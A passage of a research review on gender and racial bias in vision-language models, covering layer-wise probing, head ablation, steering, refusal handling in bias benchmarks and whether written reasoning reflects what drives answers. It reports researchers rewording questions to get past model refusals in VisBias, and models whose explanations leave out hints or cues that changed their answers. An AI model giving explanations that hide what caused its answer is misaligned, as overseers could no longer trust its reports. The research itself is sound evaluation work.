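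Some biases are also easier to locate than others. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) examined attention heads, the units within each layer that separately determine which parts of the input to combine. Switching off four heads, about 1% of the total, lowered a measure of gender bias from 0.381 to 0.362 and slightly raised accuracy. Switching off four random heads from the same layers made almost no difference. But the same approach couldn't locate age bias, and switching off the heads it selected slightly worsened that bias in the occupation tested.

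When Zhao and colleagues weakened individual layers of LLaVA, they found that a part with a large measured effect on the answer can be a poor place to intervene. A developer therefore has to test each repair directly. Ji and colleagues identified tokens that seem to carry gender information into LLaVA's answers, but didn't test whether removing that information would help the model recognise more of the male nurses.

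## How gender signals change from layer to layer

Ji and colleagues left open whether LLaVA uses the gender information in its visual tokens to judge a person's job. To find out, researchers have to separate what a model encodes (the information its vectors contain), what it uses (the information that affects its answers) and what it outputs. These can differ, since a model might encode a link between a nurse's uniform and women but write "the person" when asked to describe a picture of a nurse.

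### Encoded information may go unused

Researchers usually test what a model encodes by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as gender from the model's vectors. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) therefore removed the information and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. The researchers trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on from every vector, and repeated this until a new probe did little better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions, because any damage to the vectors could make a model worse.

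They tested this on BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. A probe identified parts of speech from BERT's final vectors with 92% accuracy. Removing that information cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 62%, while removing random directions cut it only to 90%. Another probe detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information left word prediction at 94%. The vectors encoded both properties, but only part of speech mattered for BERT's predictions.

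Researchers can also insert information from another input, a method called activation patching. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), removing information tests whether it matters to a model's behaviour, while inserting it tests whether it is enough to produce that behaviour. Zhao and colleagues, who replaced activations in LLaVA, note that a model can represent gender without using it.

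### Measuring gender with nearby words

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) compares what LVLMs encode with what they output when a picture hides the person's gender. Its measure builds on a method that *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) introduced for translating visual tokens into words.

A visual token has no word attached to it, so Krojer and colleagues ran about three million captions through a language model, stored the vectors of the words at several layers, and found the stored vectors closest to each visual token. For example, a token from an image of a tall building might be closest to "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories. Across 15 models, GPT-5 rated this method's descriptions as meaningful for 68% of visual tokens, compared with 24% and 32% for two older methods.

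Marin-Llobet and colleagues used 21 female words, such as "woman", "mother" and "she", and 21 male ones. For visual token t at layer ℓ, they found the k = 20 nearest gendered word vectors and calculated the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS):

$$LALS(t,\ell) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k} g_i$$

Here $N_k$ is the set of nearest neighbours, and $g_i$ is +1 for a female word and −1 for a male one. If 14 of the 20 neighbours are female and 6 are male, the score is (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4. The score for a whole picture is the average over the 5% of tokens with the strongest scores in either direction.

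The score was checked in several ways. Shuffling the gender labels of the words reduced the signal by 98%. Ten scenes without people had an average score of +0.001. In a kitchen scene, adding a man or a woman produced scores of the matching gender where that person stood.

They also trained a probe on 200 pictures of people whose gender was visible, and it reached 97% accuracy at layer 4 and 94.5% at layer 16. On the ambiguous pictures, the probe's estimates correlated with LALS at 0.52, so the two measures shared only about a quarter of their variance. They expected moderate agreement, because the probe had learned from visible cues that the ambiguous pictures lack. They didn't test how much the results depend on the LatentLens step, which may be less reliable in early layers.

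### Hairdressers without faces

The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, with the people faceless or obscured to hide their gender. A person then checked every picture and discarded those with visible gender markers. The four models were Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B and InternVL2.5-8B.

When asked to describe what the person was doing, the Qwen models and InternVL almost never mentioned gender. LLaVA described 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners as men, and 27% of the hairdressers as women. The researchers then asked each model to guess whether the person was male or female. The table shows the percentage of "male" answers.

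| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4.7% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Firefighter | 5.1% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7.0% | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
| Delivery driver | 7.7% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chef | 26.4% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Scientist | 49.4% | 88 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Florist | 66.0% | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
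| Waiter | 69.8% | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Librarian | 84.9% | 63 | 52 | 78 | 77 |
| Cleaner | 86.4% | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1% | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

About 80% of the answers were "male", although women make up 58% of workers in the average occupation on the list. Despite this strong male default, stereotypes still affect the answers. The share of "female" answers, averaged over the four models, has a correlation of 0.56 with the share of women in the occupation. The models chose "female" much more often for nurses than for firefighters, even though both wore clothing that hid their gender.

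The question named "male" first, which may have raised the number of male answers, though most answers for makeup artists were still female. Gemini may also have drawn some people with subtly male builds that the human checker missed. The researchers got similar results with real photographs, but they tested only construction workers and a set that mixed nurses with doctors. They didn't test photographs of hairdressers or florists, where the male default is more surprising.

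In another version, the researchers asked Qwen2-VL to list visual cues before guessing the person's gender. For a construction worker, it listed the high-visibility jacket and drill and guessed "male". For a florist, it listed the person's clothes and a crate of flowers, and wrote that a flower shop is "typically associated with women". It then added that the job isn't gender-specific and guessed "male". Nothing in its reasoning about the florist supports that guess, so the written explanation doesn't show where the male default comes from.

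### Female signals peak and fade

To see what the models encoded before they answered, the researchers calculated LALS at each layer of the language model, using 25 pictures per occupation. They found three patterns:

- For firefighters, construction workers and most other male-dominated jobs, the score leaned male from the start and usually became more male towards the output.
- For nurses and makeup artists, it leaned female early, peaked in the middle or later layers, and then fell but stayed female.
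- For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it leaned moderately female in the middle layers and collapsed near the end, sometimes becoming male. Most of the models' answers for these jobs were "male".

All four models showed these patterns, although the female signal faded least in LLaVA and most in InternVL. The signal for cleaners leaned male throughout, even though women dominate that job.

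No occupation combined a male signal inside the models with a majority of "female" answers. The researchers take this as a sign that only female signals get suppressed. But when they combined the four models' answers, only nurses and makeup artists had a female majority, which left few occupations that could have shown a suppressed male signal.

They describe the late layers as a filter that suppresses female signals and lets male ones through. A simpler explanation is that all the scores shift towards male. These made-up scores fall by 0.2 in every case:

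| Occupation | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Florist | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Nurse | +0.5 | +0.3 |

The male signal grows, the weak female signal changes sign and the strong female signal fades, as in the study, although nothing here acts specifically on female signals. Such a shift could reflect a real male default in the late layers or a poor match between word vectors and visual tokens there. Tracking the score of scenes without people through every layer would help distinguish these explanations.

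### Does the model use the signal?

To test whether the female signal affects the answer, the researchers removed it from Qwen2-VL at layer 16, where it peaks. They subtracted the average vector of the male words from that of the female words to get a gender direction, then deleted this direction from every visual token. The share of "female" answers changed as follows:

| Occupation | Before | After |
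|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 65% | 30% |
| Preschool teacher | 60% | 40% |
| Librarian | 50% | 40% |
| Pilot | 45% | 30% |
| Firefighter | 0% | 0% |

This suggests that Qwen2-VL uses the female signal and that some of it reaches the answer even though it fades in later layers. But the researchers used only 20 pictures per occupation, so the change for librarians comes from only two pictures. They also don't report deleting a random direction, the control that Elazar and colleagues used to rule out general damage to the model.

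In the reverse experiment, the researchers calculated a second direction from pictures of visibly female and male people and added it to the visual tokens in the middle layers. For three occupations where the models encoded a female signal but mostly answered "male", the share of "female" answers rose from about 22% to 100% in Qwen2-VL and reached about 97% in LLaVA. This experiment did have a control, a random vector of the same length, which had almost no effect. The results show that information about visible gender can determine the answer, but they don't show what weakened the original female signal.

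Adding the same direction in the late layers had no effect on the answer. The vectors there are several times longer, so the change may have been too small to matter. Or the model may no longer use the visual tokens by then. Zhang and colleagues found that information about relevant objects moves from the picture to the question's tokens in LLaVA's middle layers. If the same happens here, the female signal may fade from the visual tokens only after the model has used them, in which case the fading wouldn't explain the male answers.

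Marin-Llobet and colleagues also gave Qwen2-VL occupation names without pictures. For nurse, florist and librarian, the female signal in the words grew towards the output instead of fading. They conclude that the fading is specific to visual input, which fits the result. They also conclude that the gender associations originate in the image encoder, but this doesn't follow. The image encoder finishes before the first layer they measured, so the fading happens inside the language model, which may process visual tokens and words differently.

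### Could the male default come from training data?

The study makes it harder to explain the models' answers by occupational stereotypes alone. For the florist, Qwen2-VL encoded a link with women and mentioned it when asked to reason, but still answered "male". Its tendency to answer "male" by default seems to have overridden the stereotype.

The researchers doubt that this default comes simply from having more men in the training data, because it also appears for jobs where the data probably don't show mostly men. But a general default and a stereotype can affect the same answer. Suppose a flower shop makes the answer "female" twice as likely as "male", while the model's general default makes "male" four times as likely as "female". Together they make "male" twice as likely as "female", which gives it a probability of 67%. If the model always outputs the more probable word, it will answer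 "male" for every florist, even though it has learned that florists are often women.

LAION-400M's images show more men than women, though by much less than four to one. That overall ratio may not be the relevant one, because a model that can't see a face may rely on what it learned from similar pictures or from captions that don't mention gender. Seshadri and colleagues found that "engineer" captions that don't mention gender accompany images of women much less often than "engineer" captions in general do. Nobody has counted how often people with hidden faces are men in the data used to train these four models.

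Other evidence points to the training data as a source. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' CLIP models lost much of their preference for men after brief training on balanced data. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found the same layer patterns in the version of Qwen2-VL without instruction training, although the female signal faded less. The pattern therefore seems to start in pretraining and become stronger during instruction training. They note that people also tend to assume an unspecified person is male, which the models could have learned from human writing.

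The models' response to clothing colour is even easier to explain with training data. In the same pictures, giving construction workers pink hats reduced Qwen2-VL's male signal by about half, and changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the female signal. The models probably learned to associate pink with women because the two often appear together. But LALS measures closeness to words, and the word "pink" may be close to words such as "girl", so the change may show only that the model recognised pink fabric. The researchers don't report whether the colour changed the model's guesses about gender.

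### Fair and biased answers in the last ten layers

Lan and colleagues tracked the model's answer through the layers. They asked, for example, which gender or which race would do a better job as a pilot, and provided pictures only for reference. They counted an answer such as "both" or "equal" as fair, and an answer that chose a group as biased.

Each layer of a language model adds to the vector it receives, first through its attention step and then through a small network. Lan and colleagues took the vector before and after the attention step in each of the last ten layers, sent each one straight to the final layer, and recorded what the model would have answered.

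Fairness rose and fell through the layers, peaked before the last one, and dropped suddenly in the last layer. Within a single layer, one vector could produce a fair answer and the other a biased one. These results show what a model might have answered if it had stopped early, but they may be unreliable because the final layer normally receives vectors only from the layer just before it, and this method skips several layers.

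The researchers then averaged the vectors that led to fair answers and those that led to biased ones. While the model ran, they removed the biased direction from its vectors and strengthened the fair one. They calculated the directions on one dataset and tested them on another. The table shows the share of fair answers on the parallel images in PAIRS.

| Model | Gender, before → after | Race, before → after |
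|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.45 → 0.56 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0.77 → 0.84 | 0.68 → 0.77 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.73 → 0.81 |

Accuracy on ordinary questions about images fell by less than 0.3 percentage points. The models also did about as well as before on 20 questions about average differences between men and women, such as muscle mass, so they hadn't learned to answer "equal" every time.

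The improvement suggests that the models use the information in these directions. But the researchers sorted the vectors by the models' answers, so the directions may represent a tendency to produce words such as "both" rather than an association between gender and skill as a pilot.

The published formula also can't describe the whole method. It projects each vector onto the single fair direction, which would make every vector a multiple of that direction. A model with only those vectors to work from couldn't answer ordinary questions with about 80% accuracy.

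### Four attention heads in CLIP

Both of those studies examined the language model's layers. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* looked for gender bias in the image encoder of a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B. The encoder has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, or 384 in total. Its final vector is a sum of contributions from these heads and other parts, so researchers can examine each head's contribution separately.

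For each of 42 occupations in FACET, the researchers averaged each head's contribution over all the pictures and compared the result with CLIP's text vectors for the job and for groups such as "woman" and "man". They selected heads whose average was clearly closer to one group and also somewhat related to the occupation. They tested each selected head by replacing its contribution with its average over all 25,416 pictures, so that it added the same thing to every picture and could no longer help to distinguish them.

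They measured bias with Cramér's V, which for two genders is

$$V = \sqrt{\chi^2 / N}$$

where N is the number of pictures of people in a given occupation. The χ² statistic measures how far CLIP's labels for men and women differ from what they would be if gender made no difference. V is 0 when the labels have the same distribution for both genders and 1 when the labels separate the genders completely.

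Switching off the four selected heads lowered the average V only slightly, as described earlier, but the effect on doctors was much larger:

| | Women labelled "doctor" | Women labelled "nurse" | Men labelled "doctor" | Men labelled "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 13.4% | 78.2% | 37.2% | 39.4% |
| One head switched off | 26.3% | 60.9% | 38.3% | 37.8% |
| All four switched off | 29.6% | 55.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |

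A single head in the last layer produced 87% of the reduction in V for doctors. CLIP therefore uses gender information from this head to tell doctors from nurses. The researchers chose their selection thresholds by trying many combinations on the same pictures, which could have exaggerated the result. But random heads from the same layers barely changed the average V (standard deviation 0.002), so luck is unlikely to explain the overall drop of 0.019.

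The intervention raised CLIP's accuracy by 7.6 percentage points for doctors but lowered it by 5.4 points for nurses, because CLIP now labelled more nurses as doctors. The researchers conclude that the intervention moved bias from one occupation to the other, but the fall in accuracy shows only that mistakes moved. Before the intervention, CLIP correctly labelled 83.1% of female nurses and 44.9% of male nurses. If most of the new mistakes involved women, the accuracy gap between female and male nurses would have shrunk.

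For age, switching off three heads lowered the average V only from 0.224 to 0.222. The slight increase in age bias mentioned earlier was for security guards, where CLIP recognised 89.3% of young guards and 44.8% of older ones. That result is uncertain because the dataset had only 29 older guards. One of the three heads was also the main gender head, so CLIP doesn't keep the two attributes entirely separate. Age information may be spread over many heads, or the method may be worse at finding it.

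### What switching off "social neurons" does

An and colleagues looked for smaller units with DebiasLens, the sparse autoencoder method described earlier. After setting the social neurons to zero, they mixed the rebuilt vector, $\hat{v}$, with the original, v:

$$v' = \alpha\hat{v} + (1-\alpha)v$$

At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 the model receives only the rebuilt vector. The researchers usually used 0.6.

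The method made searches for faces more balanced, but most of the improvement for gender didn't come from switching off gender neurons. The researchers also switched off random neurons as a control. At α = 1, the bias scores for the smaller CLIP model's image encoder were:

| Bias measured | Random neurons off | Neurons for that attribute off |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 10.6 | 10.5 |
| Age | 90.1 | 72.7 |
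| Race | 57.6 | 43.5 |

The gender score before any change was 18.8, so rebuilding the vector accounted for nearly all of the drop. One likely reason is that the autoencoder loses some gender information when it rebuilds a vector. For age and race, switching off the matching neurons made a clear difference. Switching off the age neurons also reduced gender bias more than switching off the gender neurons did, lowering the gender score to 9.2. Of the age neurons the researchers examined, 40% also responded more to one gender.

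Rebuilding the vector can also remove useful information. At α = 0.6, accuracy on a simple ten-category image test fell from 99.5% to 97.5%, but at α = 1 it fell to 59.1%. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) removes selected directions from the original vector instead of relying on the rebuilt one. On the same CLIP model, this was 1.3 times as effective as the usual approach on FairFace and 1.7 times as effective on CelebA, and it consistently preserved more of the model's performance.

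An and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict gender from the vectors. The classifiers were 95.9% accurate on the original vectors and 95.2% accurate at α = 0.6. CLIP still encoded gender almost as clearly as before, although gender had less influence on its search results, so testing with classifiers alone would not have shown most of the improvement.

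## What safety training and written-out reasoning hide, reveal or add

Qwen2-VL encoded a link between florists and women but still guessed that most of the florists were male, so a model's answers may not reflect the associations in its vectors. Safety training and written-out reasoning also influence answers late in the process. Safety training teaches a model to refuse some questions or answer them neutrally, which affects what a bias test can measure. Written-out reasoning, in which a model explains its answer in words, can change the answer, and researchers also treat it as evidence of why the model gave that answer.

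### When a refusal counts as fairness

Bias tests treat refusals in different ways. *DeepBias* (2026) uses questions that can't be answered from the picture, offers a positive answer, a negative answer and an abstention, and counts everything except the abstention as bias. Rezaei and colleagues also score neutral answers as fair, but warn that a high score can mean that the model is unbiased, that it tends to abstain whatever the question, or that it can't interpret the picture.

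In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) treat refusals as missing data, because a refusal gives researchers nothing to compare between groups. They randomly drew 300 prompts from each of four bias tests and checked by hand how often five models refused. The table shows the percentages.

| Model | SB-Bench | ModSCAN | VLA-Gender | PAIRS |
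|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 90 | 94 | 90 | 35 |
| Gemma3-27B | 80 | 61 | 86 | 41 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 80 | 63 | 71 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 83 | 49 | 97 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 98 | 98 | 81 |

These figures include answers such as "Unsure", which is the most accurate reply when a question has no right answer, so they don't show how often safety training caused the refusal. All three open models declined more ModSCAN prompts than GPT-5 did, so refusals aren't limited to commercial models.

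Refusals can make a biased model look fair, because ModSCAN's score falls when fewer answers name a group. If Claude named a group in only 2% of its answers, its gender score couldn't exceed 0.01 out of a possible 0.5, even if it chose the stereotyped person every time. Excluding refusals would leave only six of the 300 answers. Even if five of those six fitted a stereotype, that would be weak evidence of bias, because a model choosing at random would give at least five stereotyped answers 11% of the time.

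### Asking for a story instead

Hirota and colleagues avoid refusals by asking for something that has nothing to do with the person in the picture. They attach a face from FairFace, tell the model that it is the user's photo, and set one of three tasks:

- Write a short story about an imaginary person, including the character's job, education, family and personality.
- Explain a college-level term, such as "eigenvalue" or "fugue". Another language model then picks the most technical of the explanations written for different groups.
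- Answer multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as physics and medicine.

In this test, none of the five models refused. The researchers argue that a fair model's stories, explanations and exam results shouldn't depend on the user's face, which reveals nothing about the user's knowledge or interests. For each job or other detail in the stories, they calculate

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |P(a) - 1/G|}{1 - 1/G}$$

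where G is the number of groups and P(a) is the share of the stories with that detail that the model wrote for group a. If "nurse" appears in 80 stories for women and 20 for men, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the score is 60. An even split scores 0.

They tested 16 open models and four commercial ones. These are some of the story results:

| Model | Jobs, by user's gender | All details, by gender | All details, by race |
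|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 71.7 | 48.0 | 26.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 56.2 | 42.7 | 25.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 35.0 | 21.6 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4o | 35.3 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.0 | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.6 | 14.3 | 19.5 |
| GPT-5 | 18.9 | 14.5 | 16.8 |

For jobs, InternVL3.5-14B's score corresponds to an average gender split of 86% to 14%, while GPT-5's corresponds to a split of 59% to 41%. Averaged over gender and race, the commercial models scored 19.0 and the open ones 29.3. All four commercial models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones, so the scores may not describe current products.

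The other tasks produced much smaller differences. GPT-5's gender score for explanations was 3.6, which is equivalent to giving one gender the more technical version about 52% of the time. Its exam score of 0.5 means a difference of less than one percentage point if the model gets 90% of the answers right. The paper states that men received the harder explanation in 90% of cases in computer science, but its scores don't support this, since the highest computer science score for any model, 17.5, corresponds to 59%.

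A low score on one task says little about the others, since the correlations between tasks ranged from only −0.11 to 0.21.

### What the story scores mix together

Some of the bias measured in the stories is due to chance. The researchers average over all the jobs, so a rare job counts as much as a common one, and a job that appears in only one story always scores 100. If 50 stories contain a job and the user's face makes no difference, the expected score is still about 11 for two genders and 16 for seven racial groups. GPT-5's race score of 16.8 could therefore be mostly noise. Comparing random groups of users, as Weng and colleagues did with pictures for GLIP, would show how much of each score is due to chance.

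The scores also mix the effect of the user's gender with that of the character's gender. The prompt requires the model to state the character's gender, and Hirota and colleagues accept that a fair model may write about a woman for a female user. But a model that does this and then makes its female characters nurses will score as biased, even if it inferred nothing about the user's job. That is still an occupational stereotype, but it could come entirely from the language model. Comparing stories about female characters written for male users with those written for female users would separate the two effects.

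A related experiment suggests that much of the bias arises even without a picture. Qwen2.5-7B, which processes only text, scored 21.4 for gender when the user wrote "I'm a woman" or the equivalent, compared with 27.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a photo. Hirota and colleagues suggest that a photo may trigger stereotypes more effectively than a written statement, or that training on images may have strengthened those stereotypes. The experiment changed both the model and the cue, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

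### Direct and indirect questions

In *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) gave models direct and indirect tasks. They collected 700 photographs from Google Images, ten for each combination of two genders, five racial groups and seven occupations. In the direct tasks, they asked the models about a person's income, education, politics or religion, or which of two people earned more or had more education. In the indirect tasks, the models described the photographs or completed a form about an imaginary person.

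GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro refused nearly all the multiple-choice questions, and the study counts refusals as unbiased. The researchers then rewrote the questions to get around refusals. GPT-4o still declined, but GPT-4V and Gemini-1.5-Pro answered. Both associated men with more education, and Gemini also associated men with higher incomes.

The comparison questions covered 70 pairs of people who had the same job. The researchers asked each question again in reverse and counted the pairs for which the model consistently favoured one person. For income, Gemini's rate rose from 7.1% with ordinary questions to 30.0% with rewritten ones, while GPT-4V's stayed at 2.9%. Gemini's increase may be bias that safety training had kept out of its answers. But the rewritten questions may also have confused the model, and random answers would seem to favour one person in half the pairs.

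The photographs included as many female doctors as male ones, yet "doctor" was one of the words that most distinguished Gemini's and LLaVA-1.6-13B's descriptions of men from their descriptions of women. Other differences, such as the frequent use of "hijab" for Middle Eastern people, may just reflect what the photographs showed.

The researchers filled in five of each form's 20 details at random and had the models complete the rest. They found 370 strong links between details and asked people to rate how biased each one was. For example, the models tended to list Asian people as Buddhist. The images showed only the form, so these links didn't depend on recognising faces. Llama-3.2-Vision refused 94% of the forms, so indirect tasks don't always prevent refusals.

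Huang and colleagues conclude that bias is stronger in the indirect tasks. This may be true, but each task has its own measure, so the results can't show how much stronger it is.

### Does safety training remove a stereotype?

Comparing a model before and after safety training, on tasks that neither version refuses, would be the best way to find out whether the training removes an association or only its expression. If the association were gone, the jobs in the model's stories would no longer depend on gender, and changing the gender information inside the model would no longer change those jobs. If training had affected only its expression, the model would refuse direct questions more often but write the same stories as before. Outside researchers can rarely do this with commercial models, because developers seldom release the earlier versions.

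A model can refuse to answer a question and still be biased. Gemini-1.5-Pro refused direct questions about education and income but gave stereotyped answers once the researchers got around its refusals. GPT-5 declined 97% of the VLA-Gender prompts, yet its stories gave men and women somewhat different jobs. Small open models can also encode one gender internally and give a different one in their answers. But without scores from before safety training, nobody can tell whether the training weakened these associations.

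Commercial models' stories had lower bias scores, but Hirota and colleagues doubt that safety training alone explains this, because Google reports safety measures for Gemma3, and Gemma3-12B was more biased than many models without such measures. The researchers suggest that continuous monitoring and updates help. Their results give this mixed support, as the gender score fell from GPT-4o to GPT-5 but rose from 14.3 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 21.6 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Commercial and open models also differ in their training data and probably in size.

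A reminder in the prompt not to judge people by race, gender or other physical characteristics lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gender score only slightly, from 27.3 to 25.2.

*CSR-Bench* (2026) adds to the evidence that caution learned for text may not carry over to images. Adding a picture generally made models more likely to give a biased judgement, even when it was irrelevant to the question. A few models, such as InternVL3, were about as cautious as before or slightly more so, possibly because they treated pictures of people as a sign of risk.

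### Two meanings of "reasoning"

Researchers use "reasoning" both for the text a model writes to explain an answer and for the computation inside its layers. When Ji and colleagues attributed bias to LLaVA's "internal reasoning patterns", they meant the computation, since LLaVA didn't have to write any explanation in their study.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token can depend on all the earlier ones, so a written explanation can change the answer only if it comes first. Even then, the explanation may not reveal what caused the answer, because the model's layers may already favour an answer when it starts writing, and the model may then produce text that fits it.

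### Explanations for 420 faces

*How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (Desai, Roy and Chakraborty, 2026) tested how five small open models guess people's occupations from their faces: Gemma-3-4B, the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5. The researchers used 420 FairFace portraits, 30 for each combination of two genders and seven racial groups. The models had to choose from 32 labels, including "Criminal", and couldn't decline. In separate prompts, the researchers asked for a single label, a label with an explanation, and three labels with an explanation.

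The models chose "Homemaker" and "Social Worker" more often for women, and "Criminal" and "Business Owner" more often for men. They chose "Homemaker" and "Social Worker" more often for Indian women than for women of any other group.

Asking for an explanation didn't remove these patterns. The highest counts for "Homemaker", "Criminal" and "Business Owner" fell, but the highest count for "Social Worker" rose. The models also labelled fewer women as business owners, which isn't an improvement. The count for "Criminal" fell from 8 to 5. The paper doesn't make clear whether these counts cover all groups or only one, but the five models gave even one group 150 labels, so a difference of three could easily be chance.

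The reasoning also can't have caused the change in the labels, because the prompt told the models to write the label before the explanation. Asking for an explanation might still have affected the choice by changing the prompt, but that isn't the same as reasoning through the question.

The explanations look like justifications. Qwen2.5-VL-3B cited a smile as a reason to label one man an engineer and one woman a homemaker. The smile alone can't explain both choices, and gender may have made the difference although neither explanation mentioned it. Qwen2.5-VL-3B also cited a turban as a reason for "Criminal", while LLaVA-1.5-13B cited one as a reason for "Homemaker". Desai and colleagues conclude that such explanations can make a biased guess look logical.

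### The same questions with and without reasoning

Few studies have compared the same vision-language model with and without written reasoning on a bias test. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested three open models, MiniCPM-o 2.6, Phi-3.5-vision and Qwen3-VL-8B, on 2,112 questions about pictures of people. The prompts included up to eight worked examples, which showed men, women or both. The models answered directly in one version of the test and reasoned first in the other.

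The examples' gender made almost no difference in either version. The gap between the models' error rates for men and women varied by at most 1.8 percentage points. This gap measures unequal accuracy rather than stereotypes, so it doesn't show whether reasoning weakens a link between women and nursing.

In a separate task, the models had to choose "his" or "her" for a person at work, and the examples in the prompt had a large effect. MiniCPM-o 2.6's error rate was initially 27.5 points higher for women than for men. After eight examples that showed only women, it was 27.2 points higher for men. The text and pictures in a prompt can therefore add or reverse a bias without changing the model's weights. Xiang and colleagues suggest that this happens only when the answer has to include gendered words.

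Researchers have done more comparisons with language models that receive only text, and the results vary:

- *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that turning on reasoning greatly reduced implicit bias in GPT and Claude models. The changes in Gemini and Llama models were much smaller and not statistically significant. Across all the models, reasoning had a significant effect on ten of 15 stereotypes, with the largest for race and guilt and almost none for skin tone.
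- On a Japanese test of social bias, Qwen3-30B-Thinking answered 95.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-30B-Instruct 48.1%, according to *A Japanese Benchmark for Evaluating Social Bias in Reasoning* (2026). These are separately trained versions, so written reasoning may not account for the whole difference.
- *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes cases in which stereotypes build up during the reasoning and lead to a worse answer. The length of the reasoning was a poor predictor of bias.

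*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) tested more directly whether written reasoning affects the answer. Across five language models, bias in the reasoning did not correlate strongly with bias in the answers, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised bias in some models and lowered it in others. But when the researchers inserted unbiased reasoning into the prompt, all five models gave less biased answers. Written reasoning can therefore influence an answer, even though a model's own reasoning may not reliably show what caused its answer.

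### Causes that the explanation leaves out

To find out whether a model's explanation mentions what influenced its answer, researchers have to vary that influence themselves. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) asked models which of two objects in a picture was closer to the camera. They asked each question twice, once with a hint pointing to the right answer and once with a hint pointing to the wrong one. If the answer changed with the hint, the hint had influenced it. They then used GPT-4.1 to check whether the model's explanation gave the hint as a reason.

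The models included open ones from 3 to 78 billion parameters and three commercial ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, often mentioned hints in the text, while the others almost never did. But even the models with this training rarely mentioned subtle visual influences, such as a thicker box around one object. Some explanations led towards the right answer before the model abruptly gave the other one. These switches could serve as a warning sign, though they were less common with visual influences.

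The researchers also tested a gender cue with CelebA, the celebrity portraits in which blond men are rare. Gender appeared in the written reasoning of many models, but never as a reason for the judgement of hair colour. By contrast, the background often appeared as a reason when the models classified birds as water or land birds. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning includes influences that seem reasonable, such as a lake for a water bird, and omits those that don't.

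The gender result is less certain than the results with hints because the researchers compared different photographs instead of changing one thing in the same photograph. Blond men in CelebA might have darker or shorter hair than blond women, which would make their hair colour harder to judge. If that caused the model's extra mistakes, its written reasoning would be accurate without mentioning gender. Changing the person's apparent gender while keeping the hair the same would show whether gender affected the answer.

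The researchers also had limited access to the commercial models' reasoning. OpenAI provides only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, and they had to prompt Gemini to write its reasoning out as part of the answer. An influence missing from the summary or the answer might still have appeared in the original reasoning.
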